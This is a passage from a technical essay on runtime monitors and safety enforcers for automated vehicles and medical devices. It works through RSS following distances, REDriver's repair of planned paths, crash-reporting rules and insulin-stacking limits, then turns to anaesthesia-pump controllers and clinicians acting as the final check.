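which requires only that the two coincide at some moment. A robot that ignored nine warnings and reacted to the tenth would satisfy it. The intended rule is closer to G (warning → F caution), preferably with a deadline. Each time the tool reran the check, it would attach fresh evidence to a claim that the formula does not support.

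### Failures that nobody records

If a monitor misses some kinds of failure more often than others, its recordings underrepresent those kinds. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors in daylight and 1,000 in the dark, and its monitor catches 50% of the daylight errors but only 5% of those in the dark. The recordings then contain 500 errors from daylight and 50 from the dark, so it looks as if only 9% of errors happen in the dark, when the true share is 50%.

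Engineers who trust these numbers will focus on daylight errors. If retraining removes 80% of those errors and none of the others, recorded errors fall 73%, from 550 to 150, but actual errors fall only 40%, from 2,000 to 1,200. A drop in alarms can therefore exaggerate the improvement.

Current practice makes such blind spots likely. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and articles from research and industry, covering many applications besides vehicles. It reports that practitioners typically use past incidents, intuition or trial and error to choose what to monitor. Only about 13% of the publications evaluate monitoring in industry. The review puts FOCETA's work in the largest group, in which researchers tested their methods in laboratories, simulations or small case studies. Some methods also need experts to set thresholds or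 label data, and assume the labels are always right.

Engineers can find some silent failures in hindsight. If the detector first reports a pedestrian 2.4 metres ahead of a slow car, the pedestrian was almost certainly in view half a second earlier, so software that analyses the complete recording can mark the earlier pictures as missed detections. This works only if there is a recording and the detector eventually reports the pedestrian. Accident reports, some of them required by law, reveal other failures, but by then someone may have been hurt.

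A more systematic remedy is to save some clips at random, whether or not a monitor has raised an alarm, and have people label them. With 2,000 random clips, engineers have an 86% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects one clip in 1,000, but only a 2% chance for a failure that affects one in 100,000. Random samples can therefore correct a distorted picture of common errors, but engineers will have to look for most rare ones in simulation.

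## What do road vehicles demand of monitors and enforcers?

On the road, an enforcer has little time to act and no response that is safe everywhere. It must also rely on assumptions about how other people will drive and walk. The international rules agreed in June 2026 require carmakers to monitor their automated vehicles in service, but let the makers decide what to measure and how accurate a monitor must be.

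### Stopping is not always safe

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 2 metres in a control cycle of a tenth of a second, so an enforcer can't wait for a person to judge an alarm. Many machines have a safe state to fall back on, such as power-off for a robot arm. A car can stop, but it then becomes an obstacle, and stopping suddenly can cause a crash.

Suppose an enforcer brakes a car at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s while a human driver follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then also brakes at 8 m/s². The second car hits the first about 2.4 seconds after the enforcer starts braking, at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the enforcer brakes at 4 m/s² instead and the driver still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 11 metres. Hard braking is still right when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian, but when an alarm is doubtful, the enforcer should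 take the traffic behind into account.

The car also needs somewhere to stop. The UN rules require it to reach a "mitigated risk condition", and working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, show that experts are still debating what this means. Canada has proposed listing three examples (stopped in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot) and requiring the car to select one. Under draft guidance from July 2026, a car has failed if it does not reach a safe state in the way its maker documented. The experts removed wording about the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of what happens when a stopped car's position contributes to a collision. For now, a car that stops as documented but in a dangerous place might not count as having failed.

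Stopping in the lane can also block an ambulance. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix driverless cars that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. But leaving the lane can be worse. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the robotaxi needed to detect that someone was underneath it.

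### Responsibility-sensitive safety

No enforcer can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. On a two-lane road, oncoming cars pass a metre or two away, and if one swerves at the last moment, neither braking nor steering will prevent a collision. Engineers therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the car will not cause a collision as long as other road users stay within stated limits.

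Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to define those limits. It comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the 2017 paper by researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. The rule for following another car assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a moderate rate. This gives the safe-distance formula from the Apollo tests:

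*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*₁) − *u*² / (2*b*₂)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (*v* and *u*) and the response time ρ is 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at *a* = 2 m/s² and commits to braking at *b*₁ = 4 m/s² or more, while the front car can brake at up to *b*₂ = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20² / 16 = 25. The minimum distance is

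10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

which is about two seconds of driving. If the gap falls below this, the car must respond by braking at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. The result depends heavily on the chosen values:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car can brake at only 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
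| Slippery road halves both braking rates | 70.5 m |

RSS does not prescribe these values. A monitor can measure the gap and both speeds, but it can't directly measure how hard the car ahead can brake or how much grip the road ahead will provide. Cautious values also reduce the road's capacity. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres and 2,670 with gaps of 22 metres. Large gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, which can put the car below its minimum distance through no fault of its own. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² every time this happens, it may disturb the traffic behind.

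Koopman, Osyk and Weast made similar objections in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), and also found a flaw in the formula. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide while both are still braking. If a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can manage only 4, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a negative distance, implying that no gap is necessary. But the gap shrinks by 0.75 metres during the response time and by another 1.1 metres before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed, so the car needs almost 2 metres.

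RSS is still useful despite these objections. It turns "keep a safe distance" into a rule that a monitor can check in microseconds, and its assumptions are explicit enough for a regulator to dispute. But its guarantee covers responsibility for a crash, not injury. In the earlier example of sudden braking, the driver behind would be at fault under RSS, but the people in the front car could still be hurt.

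The range of road users is also open-ended. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the UN negotiations, describes a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to explore the question further. A requirement that mentions only people may not cover a failure to detect a dog, as in the valet-parking study.

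### Repairing a plan before the car follows it

An enforcer for road traffic has to do more than prevent collisions, since a car must also obey traffic law. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, present an enforcer that changes the car's planned path instead of hitting the brakes. It sits between Apollo's planner and controller and works as follows:

1. Combine the planned path with Apollo's predictions for other road users and traffic lights, which gives a trace of the next few seconds.
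2. Compute the STL margin of this trace for a formula that expresses the traffic law.
3. If the margin is below a threshold θ, find the earliest moment at which it falls below θ.
4. Calculate how strongly each variable at that moment, such as speed or position, affects the margin.
5. Change the variable under the car's control that has the greatest effect, and pass the repaired plan to the controller.

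STL margins contain minimums and maximums, whose slopes can change abruptly, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations for the fourth step. A separate check can correct simple commands such as switching on the fog lights.

In the paper's example, a car is 44 metres from a stop line and the light is about to turn red. The plan would take the car 0.75 metres past the line after 8 seconds, when the light is red. With the threshold θ set to 10, the margin first falls below it at 6 seconds, when the car would be 8.15 metres from the line. REDriver moves the car's planned position at that moment back by 7.7 metres.

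The repaired plan still has the car crossing the line at 8 seconds, because REDriver leaves the later points unchanged. To follow it, the car would have to average 1.7 m/s between 4 and 6 seconds and then 8.3 m/s. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their repairs ignore how the variables depend on one another. The method works only because Apollo keeps producing new plans, which REDriver can repair before the car reaches the line.

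They tested it in a simulator at junctions where Apollo often broke China's traffic-light rules. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied.

| Junction | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single direction | 18 | 26 | 95 | 35 |
| T-junction, heavy traffic | 45 | 41 | 50 | 43 |

The gains at the first two junctions are large, and one threshold works well for both. But Apollo's main problem there was that it was too cautious, for example stopping at a green light when it had enough room to proceed. REDriver made it drive on, which cut the average trip at the double-lined junction from 71 to 45 seconds. The results are better evidence that REDriver improves compliance than that it prevents crashes. At the T-junction, Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop. These stops override any repaired plan, which is sensible but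 limited the improvement.

At the single-direction junction, 96 runs complied when the threshold was 0.9. A threshold of 1.0 is much worse. Many acceptable plans have a margin of exactly 1, so REDriver starts to repair plans that need no repair. The share of plans it changed rose from 4–8% to 17–52%, depending on the junction. This is a practical drawback of margins that mix metres, speeds and yes-or-no conditions.

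Checking a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, which is fast enough for a car. "Enforcement" has a weaker meaning here than in the theory, where a sound enforcer never lets a violation through. Sun and colleagues count a rule as enforced if the car complies in more than half of the runs. By that standard, they enforced seven of the 14 rules they list, and the simulator lacked the functions needed to test the other seven. They also assume that the sensor data are accurate.

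*FixDrive* (2025), by members of the same team, moves the repair from the road to the design stage. It analyses recordings of violations and near misses, then uses a language model to write driving rules that an engineer can read. This reduces the time pressure and lets the engineer reject a bad repair, but it helps only after something has gone wrong. An enforcer such as REDriver is still useful for problems that nobody has recorded.

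### What the Uber car could have done

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows why an enforcer needs more than one response. The NTSB found that the car would pause for one second before emergency braking, then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently.

When the software registered the emergency, the car was already about 5 metres too close for full braking to prevent the collision. But if the brakes had responded at once, full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 19 and given the woman another 0.4 seconds to get clear. A rule that permits hard braking only when it can prevent a crash loses these benefits. The UN rules instead require a car to aim to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid.

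An earlier, gentler response might have prevented the crash. The first change of classification, about 80 metres before impact, would not have justified an emergency stop, but the car could have started braking at 2 m/s², which is mild enough for most drivers behind to follow. After 40 metres it would have slowed to 15 m/s, and an emergency stop would then have taken another 16 metres, leaving 24 metres to spare. With this gentle braking, a false alarm would have delayed the car slightly instead of risking a collision from behind.

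The NTSB also found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Like RSS, the software relied on an assumption about other road users, but this one was plainly wrong.

### Rules that require monitoring

Several documents now call for manufacturers to monitor automated cars after release. They differ in legal force, and none sets a minimum accuracy for a runtime monitor.

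| Document | Status in December 2026 | Monitoring it calls for | Left to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | agreed; countries decide how to adopt it | monitoring and reporting in service, data recorder | signals, thresholds and accuracy |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | open to objections until the end of January 2027 | the same | the same |
| ISO 21448 | published standard | search for unknown hazards in operation | methods and acceptance criteria |
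| ISO/PAS 8800 | published specification | monitoring of learned components in operation | choice of monitors and limits |
| US Standing General Order | in force | reports of certain crashes | monitoring of everything short of a crash |

Governments established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026, with the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom among those voting for it. Regulation No. 185 has the same technical content but belongs to a separate treaty, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

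Both texts centre on the assurance case, which they call a safety case. The maker must argue with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, explains that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker must also run a safety management system for the car's whole life and back its claims with simulation, track tests and real-road driving. Late amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, require the maker to document the limits of each simulation tool and describe how the car responds to failures, for example by switching to a redundant system.

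After release, the maker must monitor how the cars perform, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The cars must carry a recorder for safety-related data. The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. One of the draft's general requirements for an automated driving system (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

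A good argument for this flexibility is that a fixed list of tests can't cover an open domain, and makers could tune their cars to pass it. But flexibility also lets one maker report every doubtful detection while another sets its thresholds so high that it finds almost nothing to report. An authority would have to examine their safety cases to spot the difference. A British paper collected by GlobalAutoRegs lists requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, so this examination may be uneven at first.

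Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or someone else's fault. This is fair to manufacturers, but someone then has to judge the cause of each collision, and the manufacturer will usually have the best data and a strong interest in the outcome.

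Near misses could provide earlier warning. The European Commission presented a test of two simple indicators on recordings of ordinary driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Because crashes are rare, most alarms from such indicators would still be false. The indicators are therefore better suited to comparing fleets or software versions than to triggering the brakes.

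Europe has little experience of assessing the safety of automated vehicles in use. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described such assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational". The article presents CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is developing a framework for monitoring and reporting.

Learned components raise further questions that the UN groups have not settled. Japan has asked for a review of end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of an accident. Enforcing safety properties on such systems is also harder, because some enforcers, such as REDriver, need a planned path that they can edit. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how makers manage AI, including their data, updates and operational monitoring, without approving every model update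 again. This would place a lot of trust in each maker's own tests, because retraining often made driving planners worse in experiments.

### What the engineering standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a detector may work as designed and still mistake a pedestrian in a grey coat for part of a wall. The older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The maker must reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones, including after the car is on sale.

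Under the standard, runtime monitors can reduce known risks, for instance by slowing the car in conditions where its detector is unreliable, and can record unfamiliar situations for engineers to study. The maker has to define and justify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for learned components, their training data, testing, the assurance argument and measures during operation. It does not specify whether a car should use a box monitor, a second sensor or another method. It also sets no limit on missed detections, understandably, since the same error can be harmless in one car and fatal in another. A maker that complies with the standard therefore still has to show that its monitor catches the errors that matter.

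### What US crash reports leave out

The UN agreement does not automatically change US law, under which makers certify their own vehicles. The main federal reporting duty comes from a standing order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version. The order applies to the companies it names, and to crashes in which the automated system was driving at the time or within the previous 30 seconds.

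- **Within five days,** companies must report crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.
- **Monthly,** they must report other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000. They must also report less costly ones if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

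A company's duty to report a crash begins when it learns of the crash from any source, including the news. But the order does not require reports of near misses or successful interventions. NHTSA argues that these would increase the burden on companies, and that the order should focus on the kinds of report that have most informed its investigations. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

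Waymo's school-bus violations show what this leaves out. US law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, had also recorded violations with cameras on its buses. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software, but regulators were still asking in November 2026 why violations had continued.

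The order did not require Waymo to report these events, because a car that passes a bus without touching anyone has not crashed. The cars' own monitors may not have helped if they relied on the driving software's decision about whether to stop. The cameras on the buses detected them because they were independent of the car and checked a simple rule.

The case also shows how a fleet could test a repair. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 bus encounters ends in a violation, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A large fleet could collect these fairly quickly, but the count is reliable only if something other than the driving software identifies the buses and their lights.

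US regulators are considering broader rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules describes objective, repeatable tests of driving skills and metrics for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. Such metrics could cover violations that cause no crash, but only if the final rule requires companies to look for them.

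## What do medical devices demand of monitors and enforcers?

A car's brakes respond within half a second, but a drug can take minutes or hours to act, and nobody can take back a dose. An enforcer for a medical device therefore has to evaluate each dose by the state it will lead to in the patient, including the effect of earlier doses. It also has to handle patients who respond differently to the same dose and sensors that drift or come loose.

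A medical device can do as much harm by stopping as by carrying on. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, so a pump that stops for several hours can make them dangerously ill, and a patient whose anaesthetic runs out may wake during surgery. With surgical robots, a single movement can do permanent harm. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, gives perforated tissue as an example. It lists shields among the standard safeguards, but warns that shields with fixed safe sets can be too cautious.

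### Insulin that is still active

Suppose a person's blood glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 50. The person took 2 units an hour ago, and 1.5 of them have yet to act. Engineers call this remainder insulin on board. Ignoring food and background insulin, glucose will settle at

*G* − *S* · (*I* + *u*)

where *G* is the present glucose, *S* the drop per unit, *I* the insulin on board and *u* the new dose. With no new dose, the result is 180 − 50 · 1.5 = 105, so the person needs nothing more. A controller that considers only present glucose would order (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units, which would bring glucose down to 35. That is far below 54, a common threshold for severely low glucose, and could cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. The usual name for this mistake is insulin stacking.

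An enforcer that wants to keep glucose above 80 has to limit the new dose to

*u* ≤ (*G* − 80) / *S* − *I*

| Glucose now | Insulin on board | Glucose with no new dose | Largest permitted dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 180 | 2.0 units |
| 180 | 1.5 units | 105 | 0.5 units |
| 155 | 1.5 units | 80 | 0 |
| 130 | 1.5 units | 55 | none is low enough |

In the last row, present glucose is normal, but stopping the pump can no longer prevent a low; only food or another drug can. The product *S* · *I* plays the same role as a car's stopping distance, so the enforcer has to act before the margin between present glucose and the lower safety limit is smaller than *S* · *I*.

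The stopping distance also differs between patients, and it changes for the same patient after exercise. If one unit might lower glucose by 60 instead of 50, the permitted dose in the second row falls from 0.5 to 0.17 units. An enforcer that limited doses to suit the most insulin-sensitive patient possible would leave everyone else with high glucose, which damages tissue over time.

### What insulin pumps already do

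Automated insulin delivery is the most widely used medical example of this kind of control. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. According to the 2026 paper *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, many systems use model predictive control, partly because engineers can write dose limits into the calculation.

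Tandem's Control-IQ, on the US market since 2020, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces background insulin if the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it if the forecast is below 70. If the forecast is above 180, it can give a correction dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount and at most once an hour. These last two limits, which guard against stacking, are simple rules around a conventional algorithm. Users still have to announce their meals.

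All of this depends on the sensor's accuracy. Under US rules, makers of sensors that feed automated dosing systems must show that more than 70% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL fall within 15% of a reference measurement, so almost 30% may be further off. At 120 mg/dL, a 15% error is 18 mg/dL, or 0.36 units of insulin in the example above.

A faulty sensor can also make an enforcer do harm. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods, and reported seven deaths and 736 severe adverse events worldwide that might be connected. An enforcer that relied on such a sensor would withhold insulin the person needed, even though it was following its rules correctly.

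Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, count 92 US recalls and 2.73 million adverse-event reports for such systems over about a decade. The number of reports is hard to interpret because a report does not establish that the device caused the harm.

### Monitors for learned insulin controllers

Researchers have begun to test learned controllers in patients. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, describes a pilot in which people used both a neural network and an established predictive algorithm. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the algorithm. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the algorithm. The network needed a sixth of the computation. These results are encouraging, but a pilot is too small to reveal rare failures.

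Researchers have tested most monitors for such controllers only in simulation. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents twelve STL rules about glucose, its trend and the insulin on board. One rule forbids the controller from reducing insulin when glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is below a threshold and falling. The researchers learned the thresholds from simulated runs with injected faults, such as frozen readings. When the controller broke a rule, the monitor either stopped the insulin or gave the maximum dose, which prevented 54% of the hazards.

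The twelve rules take account of insulin on board but would miss the stacking example, because none of them forbids *more* insulin while glucose is above target, however much is still active. The monitor could flag a problem only after glucose had fallen below 110, when the 1.5 units still active would bring it down to 35.

KnowSafe, from an overlapping team, relies on forecasts instead. One neural network predicts the next 30 minutes and another the next two hours. If a forecast leaves the range from 70 to 180, the system plans a path back and calculates the doses to follow it. Training penalises physiologically implausible forecasts, such as glucose that changes too fast. In 6,545 simulated runs that had ended in a hazard, KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of the hazards, compared with 50.9% for fixed rules and 52.7% for similar networks without the medical knowledge.

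The gain is large, but the test was easy in some respects. The simulated patients neither ate nor exercised, the safety system received correct sensor readings in the main tests, and the training data contained the same patients and types of fault as the test data. The short-range network's typical error was 0.4 mg/dL in one simulator and 2.9 in the other, but the method's error on recordings from real patients was 6.4 to 7.7. Zhou and colleagues could not test hazard prediction on those recordings because they contained too few hazards.

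### When the patient is new

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained controllers with eight methods meant to respect safety limits. They trained each controller on one simulated patient and tested it on others of the same age group and type of diabetes. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight methods, and the eighth started at only 37%.

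They then added a shield that forecasts glucose for the controller's preferred actions, adapting its forecasts to each patient's recent data. The shield penalises any of these actions that would take glucose below 80 or too high. The table shows time in range for four of the controllers, with and without the shield.

| Training method | Type 1, alone | Type 1, shielded | Type 2 with pump, alone | Type 2 with pump, shielded |
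|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 77.5% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 93.0% |
| CPO | 80.8% | 85.5% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| CUP | 73.6% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| PCPO | 35.3% | 35.1% | 41.6% | 43.6% |

The average gain for type 1 diabetes across all eight methods was 4.5 points. The shield can't compensate for a bad controller, because it only selects from actions the controller already ranks highly.

A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made control worse. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which caused low glucose. It then treated the lows with food, which raised glucose again. The stacking example suggests that an enforcer that reacts to the present state would behave this way.

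Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with a given probability, any permitted action keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with at least that probability. Their shield is weaker than this suggests because it makes dangerous actions less likely instead of blocking them. If the controller gives a bad dose a 90% chance and a good one 10%, a penalty of 5 on the bad dose's log probability still leaves it a chance of about 6%. The shield also switches its forecasts off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where they had caused too many corrections, which leaves decisions to the controller just as glucose is becoming low. The researchers acknowledge that an unannounced meal could invalidate the forecasts.

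The shield's prediction horizon matters as much as its accuracy. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes a learned controller that simulates 30 possible futures, each 30 minutes long, and filters out unsafe ones. In the stacking example, suppose a fifth of the old insulin and a tenth of the new dose act within that time. Glucose would then be 158 mg/dL after 30 minutes, which looks safe even though it is on course to fall to 35 mg/dL.

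Meals are difficult to handle even with a long forecast. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a controller that has formal safety guarantees and needs neither meal announcements nor calibration for each patient. Any such guarantee must assume a limit on how fast glucose can rise, since injected insulin generally acts more slowly than sugar.

*Harnessing a Digital Twin for Personalized Type-1 Diabetes Care* (Abdelghany, Hamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of DejaVu to monitor a neural controller connected to a virtual patient. The monitor pauses insulin below 50 mg/dL, raises a flag above 250, suspends the control loop if the sensor reads zero, and ignores sudden jumps. In a test with injected noise, it flagged the false spikes before the controller could respond with too much insulin. But pausing at 50 is very late, because half a unit of insulin still active would take the person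 in the example down to 25. The paper also gives two limits for jumps between readings, 50 mg/dL in the text and 100 in the formula, and under the formula the monitor would miss a false jump of 70.

### Pacemakers

A pacemaker's pulse makes the heart muscle contract almost at once, so an enforcer can usually work from the current state and a few timers. The pacemaker enforcer that Pinisetty and colleagues described in 2017 sends a pulse itself if one is overdue. It builds on *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), which describes how to generate enforcers automatically from a safety automaton that refers to both the heart's signals and the pacemaker's. The enforcer needs no access to the pacemaker's code, which would also suit a learned controller, although the researchers applied it to a conventional pacemaker model.

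That version handles only signals that are present or absent in each cycle, and support for numerical signals is left to future work. It can therefore enforce the timing of a pulse but not its strength, and it could not limit the size of an insulin dose.

### The anaesthesia study

FOCETA's medical case study concerns a pump that keeps a patient unconscious during surgery. The usual measure of how deeply unconscious the patient is is the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. It runs from 100 for a fully awake patient to 0 for no measurable activity. *A minimum Time-to-Target MPC approach for depth of hypnosis* (Milanesi, Consolini and colleagues, 2024) gives a target of 50 and an acceptable range of 40 to 60. Too little anaesthetic can lead to traumatic awareness, and too much to delirium or dangerously low blood pressure.

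Propofol, a common anaesthetic, goes into the blood but acts in the brain. Soltesz, van Heusden and Dumont (2020), in *Models for control of intravenous anesthesia*, describe the delay with the equation

d*C*ₑ/d*t* = *k* · (*C*ₚ − *C*ₑ)

where *C*ₚ is the concentration in the blood, *C*ₑ the concentration where the drug acts, and *k* a constant. Suppose *k* is 0.4 per minute, and the pump brings the blood to 4 micrograms per millilitre and holds it there. For a patient in whom that concentration eventually gives a BIS of 50, a standard dose–effect curve gives these values:

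| Minutes | Concentration at the site of action | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 90 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 77 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 57 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 51 |

After two minutes the patient seems too lightly anaesthetised, although the blood already contains the right amount of propofol. An enforcer that required more propofol whenever the bispectral index (BIS) exceeded 60 would cause an overdose.

The reading can also be late. Python Anesthesia Simulator's *Pharmacodynamics* includes a model in which the delay grows from zero to 120 seconds as signal quality falls from 100 to 0. At a quality of 50, the monitor would show 90 when the true value was already 77. *Kalman filter soft sensor to handle signal quality loss* (Wahlquist, Paolino and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy measurements with a model's predictions. The estimate then relies more on the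 model, which may not fit the patient.

FOCETA's engineers connected these parts:

- A recurrent neural network, trained on collected data, proposes the next dose.
- A second learned component estimates the depth of anaesthesia from the patient's vital signs.
- A virtual patient with adjustable age, weight and sex receives the dose and returns a BIS value.
- A test manager sets the starting dose and the target. The engineers based some of its scenarios on interviews with doctors about their usual steps during operations.
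- DejaVu monitors check the signals against formal rules.

In the intended design, an anaesthesiologist, whom the engineers call a human shield, decides every dose. The engineers thought full automation was unlikely to satisfy regulators or users.

They then refined the controller and connected an external hardware board, while the rest of the simulation stayed the same. The test succeeded if the results did not change. The outcomes listed on CORDIS include laboratory tests of hardware and software, monitors that detect abnormal situations, and repeated refinement. No patients took part, since the project could not run clinical studies.

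The study shows that engineers can move a drug controller from a model towards real hardware while keeping the same monitors. This is useful, but matching results don't show that the doses are safe. A controller that overdosed the virtual patient in software would still pass the comparison if it gave the same overdose on the board. The virtual patient also varies only in ways its designers included.

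AbdElSalam, Bensalem and colleagues later used a similar platform for a controller that adjusts the propofol rate itself (*Digital twin for the formal analysis of a depth of anesthesia controller*, 2025). They designed the controller to tolerate noise in the BIS readings and in the measured infusion rate, and checked its behaviour with temporal-logic rules. *In-silico evaluation of three control methodologies with model adaptation* (2025) compares its algorithms' doses with those that anaesthesiologists gave, and reports a considerable match. The comparison can't show how patients would have responded to the algorithms' doses where the two differed.

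### The clinician as the final check

Unlike a computed shield, a person acting as the shield cannot be proven to block unsafe actions. Suppose the controller proposes a dose every minute during a two-hour operation, and one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous. The anaesthesiologist then reviews 120 proposals per operation and sees a dangerous one about once every 17 operations. FOCETA's engineers note that an anaesthesiologist may be under stress and looking after more than one patient.

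Evidence from other parts of medicine suggests that people are poor at this kind of task. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units at a US hospital, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed were false. Staff who hear that many false alarms learn to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Adding another monitor, even a fairly accurate one, can make this worse.

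People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time. Approving a dose is a different task from reading a mammogram, but anaesthesiologists may be swayed too, since they have less time and usually see a plausible number.

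The final check on an insulin pump at home is often a patient who is asleep. Buckingham and colleagues found in 2005 that children with diabetes woke to 29% of individual glucose alarms at night, and to 66% of episodes with at least one alarm. An enforcer that relies on someone eating sugar therefore needs to warn early and repeatedly, and to alert a second person.

Combining an automatic limit with a clinician's judgement seems better than relying on the clinician alone. The pump could block any dose whose predicted effect is clearly dangerous, and prompt the anaesthesiologist for a decision only when the prediction is uncertain or the sensor signal is poor. The anaesthesiologist would then face fewer, more meaningful decisions and have more attention left to notice problems that no sensor reports, such as a disconnected drip.

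### What the rules require

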